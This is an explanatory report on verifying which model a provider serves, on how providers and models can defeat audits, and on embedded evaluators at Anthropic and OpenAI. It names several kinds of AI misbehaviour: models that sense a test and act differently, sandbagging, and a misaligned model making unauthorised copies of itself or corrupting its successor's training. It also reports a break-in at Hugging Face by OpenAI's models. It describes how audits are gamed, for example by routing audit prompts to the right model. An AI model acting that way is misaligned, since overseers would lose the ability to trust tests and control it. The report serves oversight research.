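Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The theorems show that FlashProve accepts honest proofs and almost never accepts false statements, and that its proofs reveal nothing about the model's weights.

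FlashProve has a fast verifier in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the theorem about false statements. The two gave the same result on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct but doesn't prove it. Pogorelec adds that the team won't promise its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody still has to read the Lean statements and check that they mean what they should.

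Nobody has formally verified the program that writes the proofs. A fault in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights, so the provider bears most of the risk.

### Comparing samples from outside

An outsider can also compare the provider's replies with replies from a reference copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens, with an average of ten per snippet. This gave 250 replies from each source. Their test counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position, then calculates

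D = (average matches between two reference replies) + (average matches between two provider replies) − 2 × (average matches between one of each).

If the same model wrote all the replies, D should be about zero. Suppose two reference replies match in 6 positions on average, two provider replies also match in 6, and mixed pairs match in only 5. D is then 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. To see whether chance could explain this, a program can shuffle the labels "reference" and "provider" a thousand times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 2 or more, the test reports a difference.

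In simulations with altered models, such as quantised or watermarked ones, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, counting each model sold by each provider as one endpoint. Eleven of the 31 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag only one or two of 31 honest endpoints on average, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven flags. But a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting also changes the output, so these results don't show that the eleven endpoints were fraudulent. Some endpoints' output differed more from the reference than a different model's would have.

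Later work has found ways to defeat the test. When Cai and colleagues tried it on 8-bit copies of smaller models, it detected them less than 20% of the time, usually little more often than the false alarm rate. A provider can also weaken the signal by substituting only some of its replies. If it replaces a share q, the expected value of D falls to q² times its value under full substitution. With one reply in ten replaced, the signal is a hundredth as strong, and the auditor needs roughly 25,000 replies instead of 250. At Gao and colleagues' prices that would still cost less than $100, but the provider might notice 25,000 requests to continue the same snippets of Wikipedia. A provider that recognises audit prompts can send them to the right model and pass the test however many replies the auditor collects.

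Asking a model for its name doesn't help identify it, since the provider can add a hidden instruction to answer "Llama". The probabilities that the model gave to each token are much more informative than the text, but 4 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't disclose them.

Researchers have extended these audits to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined Gao and colleagues' test with a fingerprinting method and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions. It cautions that passing the test doesn't guarantee faithful service. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), tested on 16 models, also estimates what share of the replies came from a substitute. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) examines cases where the provider may run the right model but with less reasoning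 effort than the customer paid for.

### Which to rely on

| | FlashProve | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prefill, borne by the provider | Under $1 per audit in 2024, borne by the auditor |
| Cooperation | Provider must commit to its weights and produce the proofs | Ordinary customer access, plus a reference copy |
| Conclusion | Near certainty about the tokens checked, for the integer version | Statistical evidence that two sets of replies differ, with a chosen false alarm rate |
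| What stays hidden | Weights and intermediate results, but not the architecture | Everything except the replies |

The need for a reference copy is a serious limitation with closed models. A customer can compare a reseller's GPT-5 with OpenAI's, but has nothing independent to compare OpenAI's with. The testers in the running example could create their own reference by saving a few hundred replies during the safety test, then compare these with the public service's replies later. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights. With FlashProve, they could ask for proofs during the test and check that customers' proofs refer to the same commitment.

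Developers have some reason to cooperate with verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that verifiable inference also protects them against insiders and against tampering with their models. A reseller that swaps models has no such reason, nor does a developer that knowingly serves an untested model. An outside test that takes few resources will catch careless substitution, but a proof is much stronger evidence when the provider expects the test.

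### Proving a random share of replies

Not every reply needs a proof. Suppose a provider sends a million short replies a day, uses the integer version of its model, and secretly gives 1% of the requests to a cheaper one. If a regulator picks 300 replies at random and demands full proofs, the chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

At FlashProve's batch speed, one H100 could produce 300 proofs in about 46 minutes, while proving all million replies would occupy more than 100 H100s around the clock. The required sample size hardly depends on the total, so 300 proofs would work about as well for a billion replies. But if each proof covered only one token, and the cheaper model chose the same token as the right model 80% of the time, the chance of catching the provider would fall to about 45%.

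The order of events is crucial:

1. At the end of the day, the provider builds a Merkle tree of all its prompts and replies and publishes the root.
2. The regulator draws 300 entries with random numbers that nobody could have predicted.
3. The provider hands over those entries and their proofs. A missing proof counts as a failure.

If the provider knew the selection before it answered, it could use the right model for those 300 requests and the cheaper one for everything else. If it learned the selection after answering but before publishing the root, it could still replace the 300 replies in its records.

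Customers must also be able to check that the tree contains the replies they received. Otherwise, the provider could send them one reply and record another. This could conceal what a different model had told people, though it wouldn't save money, since the provider would still have to run the right model on every request to be safe.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies random checks within a single reply. The provider commits to the whole trace and proves only random pieces of it, in the same floating-point arithmetic that the service used. A hash of the commitment determines which pieces are checked, so a dishonest provider can make trivial changes and retry until the selection misses the wrong pieces. Song allows for this by using larger samples. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random pieces are all correct is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and the chance of success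 within 2⁶⁴ attempts is still below 2⁻⁴⁰.

At the default settings, though, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, so a proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

### Safety and other models

A regulator could establish that the tested weights produced every public reply and still not know whether the replies are safe. A proof is equally valid for a harmless answer and for instructions to build a weapon, and a model may behave differently in use than under test. A company can also change how its service behaves without changing the weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a notice in Claude Fable's documentation saying that the model's behaviour would be silently degraded if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier models.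 A proof of the weights alone might not expose such a change, for example if the company made it by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt.

The developer's stronger in-house model wouldn't affect any of these results. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help regulators enforce limits on the pace of AI development by showing that a company's chips were busy answering requests. But as 孙 notes, these proofs show only that the declared work took place and can't rule out that the company was training other models at the same time.

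*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that international agreements could require developers to make a commitment to every saved version of a model, during and after training. They would lodge these commitments with an independent body without revealing the weights. Inspectors could later check whether the developer had registered an unfamiliar model, but they would first have to find the model.

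## Testing through access the developer grants

Proof that a reply came from the tested weights is only as reassuring as the test itself. Most outside testers reach a model through an interface that the developer built and can close. What they can conclude depends on how much of the model the interface exposes.

### From queries to weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see. With *black-box* access, auditors can only send prompts and read replies. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights, and lets auditors *fine-tune* it, which means training it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers documents about how the developer built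 and tested the model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test questions and look for prompts that defeat the safeguards | A failure exists, if a query finds one |
| Queries with internal signals | Use token probabilities or activations to guide the search | The same, with a better chance of finding rare failures |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on a few new examples | Whether a dangerous ability lies behind the model's refusals |
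| Weights | Calculate which changes to a prompt are likeliest to cause a failure, and study the model's internal workings | Stronger evidence about worst-case behaviour, and some evidence that a failure is absent |
| Documents | Examine the training data, the code and the company's own test results | Whether the developer took shortcuts, and which risks its tests missed |

A model that refuses 1,000 requests for help with a nerve agent may lack the knowledge to make one, or it may have that knowledge and have been trained to refuse. An auditor can't easily tell which from queries alone, but if the model starts answering after fine-tuning on a few examples, it probably had the knowledge already. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who tests only refusals could badly underestimate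 how dangerous the model would be if someone stole the weights.

Access to a model's activations can also help an auditor who suspects that the model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. Comparing replies can reveal examples of this, but finding none proves little. The auditor can train a simple program to guess from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the model probably isn't using that information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

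*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the system itself. This is a good reason not to rely on documents alone. But the paper states that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the developer gives auditors the same system as other users and the model behaves the same way for both.

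Auditors can rarely do much more than query a model, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that they still have days rather than weeks for testing. It proposes three standard levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. Readers could tell a thorough test from a quick one if evaluators stated which level they had.

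Developers reasonably worry that deeper access could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors send their programs to the developer, which runs them on the real model and returns the results. The auditors could first test the programs on a mock model. Some results would still be risky to return, because certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. The auditors would also have to trust the developer to run the programs honestly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site evaluation as preferable but unfeasible for now, so it proposes technical safeguards for remote evaluation, including ways to verify inputs and outputs.

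### Passing an audit with two changed answers

Deeper access matters largely because a developer can give auditors different answers from the ones it gives customers. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and a regulator allows the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The regulator submits 400 test applications, 200 from each group. The model would approve 112 from the first group (56%) and 100 from the second (50%), a gap of 6 points, so the bank would fail.

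If the bank recognises the regulator's applications, it can approve two more from the second group. That group's approval rate rises to 51%, the gap falls to 5 points, and the bank passes without changing how it treats other applicants.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that the number of answers a provider must change is at least

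(d − ε) × n,

rounded up, where d is the true gap, ε is the permitted gap, and n is the size of the smaller group in the test. In the example, this is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the smaller group had only 40 applications, one changed answer could be enough.

The regulator might already know some of the bank's real answers, perhaps from ordinary customers, and could include those applications as checks. If the bank can't recognise them, five checks have only about a 2.5% chance of catching one of the two changed answers, and 50 checks have about a 22% chance.

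Auditors can try to prevent this by choosing their questions carefully. Researchers call an audit *manipulation-proof* if every model that could have given the recorded answers is about equally fair. The provider could still switch models after such an audit, but not to a much less fair one without contradicting a recorded answer. Careful questioning can achieve this for simple models. For example, if a bank approves everyone above a single income threshold, a few well-chosen applications reveal the threshold, and with it every other decision.

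A large model is far more flexible and can treat 400 known applications one way and almost all others another, so the recorded answers hardly constrain its other answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) derives conditions under which efficient manipulation-proof audits are impossible. It concludes that a platform with a large-capacity model can always game the audit without losing much accuracy, even if the regulator knows what type of model it uses. The experiments used models for tabular data, but the problem should be at least as bad for language models, which are much larger.

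### Keeping the questions secret

The easiest remedy is for the regulator to conduct the audit without announcing it. The regulator can apply for loans through ordinary accounts, much as Gao and colleagues used ordinary access to look for model substitution. In both cases, the provider may recognise the requests.

An official search tool does not keep an auditor's questions secret either. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets outsiders search the advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. This removed some real scams, but it also made scams seem rarer to the regulators than they were.

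Godinot and colleagues propose using cryptography to hide which questions the regulator picks. In the loan example, the bank and the regulator would agree on a pool of, say, 2,000 applications, and the bank would commit to an answer for each. The regulator would then fetch 400 of those answers using *private information retrieval*, a method for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The bank could no longer change only the answers the regulator checks. The method adds little overhead, because the model runs normally and each lookup in a small database takes about a millisecond.

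The gain is modest. In one calculation based on credit card data, a provider wanted to hide half of the gap between men and women. It had to change 38 of 6,750 answers in an ordinary audit, and 152 of 13,500 when it didn't know which half of the pool the auditor would use. With 50 independent checks, the chance of detection rose from 20% to 36%. The 36% figure assumes that the provider removes the entire gap from the pool to be fairly sure of passing. A provider that accepted a higher risk of failing could change fewer answers.

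The bank also knows all 2,000 applications in the pool, so it could treat every one of them fairly and keep treating its real customers as before. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Running the model on encrypted questions would remove it, but that is still too slow and awkward for most uses.

An auditor can also use *prior knowledge*. For example, a regulator with records of who repaid past loans could notice that the bank's answers fit those records suspiciously badly. Godinot and colleagues describe earlier work showing that this can expose manipulation, provided the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. But models that haven't been manipulated also make mistakes, so a poor fit is only a reason to investigate further.

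### Checking against a second source

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests came to light through data gathered outside the official tests. In those tests, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. During normal driving, the controls did much less.

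In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from diesel cars driven on American roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests, after American regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation for the discrepancy.

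The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could get a car and drive it. Auditors can test a public AI service in much the same way, but they cannot test an in-house model without the developer's permission.

A second source can also expose an honest mistake. Facebook had given academics a large dataset on how people viewed and shared links. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then found that it had left out American users with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half of its users in the country. It apologised and described the omission as a technical error. The omission was especially likely to distort research on political behaviour, since the missing users were probably less political than the rest. Without the public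 report, the academics would have had little reason to suspect an error, because Facebook was their only source.

Even accurate results can mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous replies. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the Arena had let a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would be expected to put the best score about two standard deviations above the average. The Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit versions for testing, so companies that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly.

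That reply answers the complaint about favouritism better than it answers the statistical one, because readers of a ranking need to know how many attempts each company made, regardless of who was allowed to make them. Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The released version later ranked 32nd.

### When the model notices the test

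Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the software that detected the test, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone at the developer intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares the two cases and warns that a model could do what the evaluator wants during the test and pursue other aims later, or could *sandbag*, which means deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do.

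AI models now commonly recognise when they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In AISI's sabotage tests, every model examined could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. Models may not do this unprompted, but a later result makes that possibility much less reassuring. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which covered research AISI published in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test.

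The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, but it may not have behaved differently in all of them. In the worst case, a model would never misbehave when it suspected a test. If such a model misbehaved in 1% of ordinary tasks and suspected nothing, 1,000 test runs would include about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it were suspicious in 96% of those runs, it would behave as it ordinarily does in only 40, and there would be a 67% chance that none of the 40 contained misbehaviour.

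A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the developer's own tests as much as an outsider's. An independent evaluator can correct for a company's desire for a good result, but not for this problem. If the company and the evaluator each run 1,000 tests and find nothing, the second result adds much less than it seems to, because the model may have suspected it was being tested both times. Hiding the questions from the company doesn't help if the model can recognise them by their content.

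The auditor's identity may also affect how a model responds. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, kept the tasks the same but changed who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models. If a future model mentions tests less often, it might therefore be less suspicious, or it might only be disclosing its suspicions less often.

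Krywko also describes a disagreement between Steinhardt and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies. Chiodo wants to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both have a point. Records of real use are the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's road tests, but nobody should wait for a real attack on a power grid to learn whether a model would help with one.

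Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outsiders white-box access. Outsiders could then look for signs of suspicion that the model doesn't put into words, or try to suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic already looks for such signs itself. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% doesn't conflict with AISI's 96% because they measure different things.

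The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, those choices changed. The criticism is fair because the percentage alone doesn't show whether a model under test becomes slightly more polite or stops sabotaging its work, and the second is a much bigger problem.

### An interface required by law

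All the access described so far depends on the developer's consent or on what ordinary customers can see. The EU has tried to make research access compulsory for the largest online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give researchers access to data (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The access is meant for studying systemic risks, such as harm to elections or children. National regulators vet researchers who want internal data, and a separate rule covers data that is already public.

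Researchers can wait years for a company to grant access, as happened with X, formerly Twitter. The European Commission opened a case against the company in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X then had six months to carry out the plan. Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027, about three years after the case began.

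The law also leaves unclear what a platform must hand over. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor its more detailed rules define "data", and that platforms favour a narrow reading limited to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A platform can also deliver flawed data on time. A regulator that checked only whether Facebook had supplied its data would not have noticed that half of Facebook's American users were missing from it. Godinot and colleagues cite audits of TikTok's research interface as evidence that official data can fail to reflect what users see.

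Article 40 now applies to an AI developer, OpenAI, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Bruns finds the label odd, but notes that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services. Researchers could use Article 40 to study, for example, how ChatGPT answers Europeans' questions about an election. It is much less clear that they could use it to obtain OpenAI's weights, fine-tune a model, or test a model that only the company's employees can use.

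## Evaluators invited inside AI companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, but answers to another organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting such evaluators in 2026.

### Why the finished model isn't enough

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final *checkpoint*, the saved version of a model that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise before release, while the company is using the model internally. For example, a misaligned model could set up unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers or corrupt the training of its successor.

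Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. Testing a model cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it, or what managers do when a monitor raises an alarm. A final test is even less reliable when the model can tell it is being tested.

Apollo Research's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo Research had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published a week earlier by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reached much the same conclusion.

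GovAI adds that embedding can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. Evaluators who work on the company's own machines don't need to take anything away, which eases the worry that outside audits could leak a model's weights. GovAI recommends that companies start with assessments of how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

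METR had wanted more dependable access for some time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes a period when METR had tried informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements with any of them. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, at first relying partly on information it requested from the companies.

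### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Within a week, an open letter from evaluators and academics also cited supportive statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

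The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so Microsoft is missing despite Nadella's statement. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but the Accord gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the White House published in December:

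| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The promises are voluntary and, as Stan points out, set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

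A company could also choose almost any auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them. That is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedy, which includes accreditation where appropriate, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

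Anthropic described its own arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had started giving METR employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools.

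Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions instead. The public has to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is better than trusting the company's only if the evaluator is competent and free to disagree with the company.

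OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the access agreed.
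- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative result so far comes from an assessment that began before any of these pledges. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

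According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

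METR had less access than an employee would. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems. Only the last two weeks of the assessment came after Anthropic's October announcement, so the assessment's limits are weak evidence about how the newer arrangement will work.

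METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth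 in computing power didn't explain the change, and guessed, much more tentatively, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR says that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

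Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a company has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would help its competitors do the same, which could make the danger worse. But the information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage motivated a particular cut.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Readers might reasonably take an evaluator's word for a simple fact, such as how many chips are in a building, but they have more reason to want the evidence itself when experts could interpret it differently.

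Still, the public learned something from METR's access that it could not have learned by querying Claude. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

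The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such figures. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

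In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, although the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that METR's findings made many people expect advanced AI sooner. These people relied on both METR's reputation and the published data, and it is hard to say how much on each.

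### What a company may keep out of a report

A veto is the strongest control a company can have over an evaluator's report. Suppose ten companies each admit an evaluator, and four of the assessments go badly. If every company has a veto, the public may see only the six favourable reports. All six could be accurate and still mislead anyone who judged the industry by them. Readers could not assume that a missing report had been vetoed, because it might be delayed or the assessment might never have taken place. If the companies can only redact evidence, all ten conclusions appear, but some have little visible support.

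A redaction right does much less harm if the evaluator may say when the company has used it. METR's terms let it disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. If METR reports no important redactions, readers can infer there were none. If METR could not disclose redactions, readers might be unable to tell a complete report from a heavily cut one.

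For the assessment published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Its redaction rights under the October terms seem narrower. Anthropic promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. How much is withheld in practice will depend largely on how Anthropic interprets "sensitive".

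OpenAI's terms restrict publication in other ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms of Apollo Research's agreement.

| Assessment | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, published in November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
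| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about internal-only models. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also decline to confirm what employees said | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

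The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that this model deceived its users far more often than the public ones, it could not publish the result. The developer in the running example could host an evaluator on these terms, and the public would still know nothing about its stronger in-house model. The restriction would matter more if companies kept more of their best models for internal use.

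OpenAI would not be able to hide such a finding from everyone, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This is a safeguard if the committee acts on what it reads, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has.

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair argument for this, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But the restriction also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish information that formal documents leave out.

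NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Under those terms, an employee with a serious complaint about the company may well decide not to raise it. By contrast, METR's September agreement with Anthropic about the break-ins lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR.

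Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep where it matters most for checking important safety claims.

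Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators when nobody forced it to, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. This seems right. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so the shortfall doesn't depend on a critic's reading of the terms. OpenAI may still make up the shortfall, since it and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

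### The evaluators' own conditions

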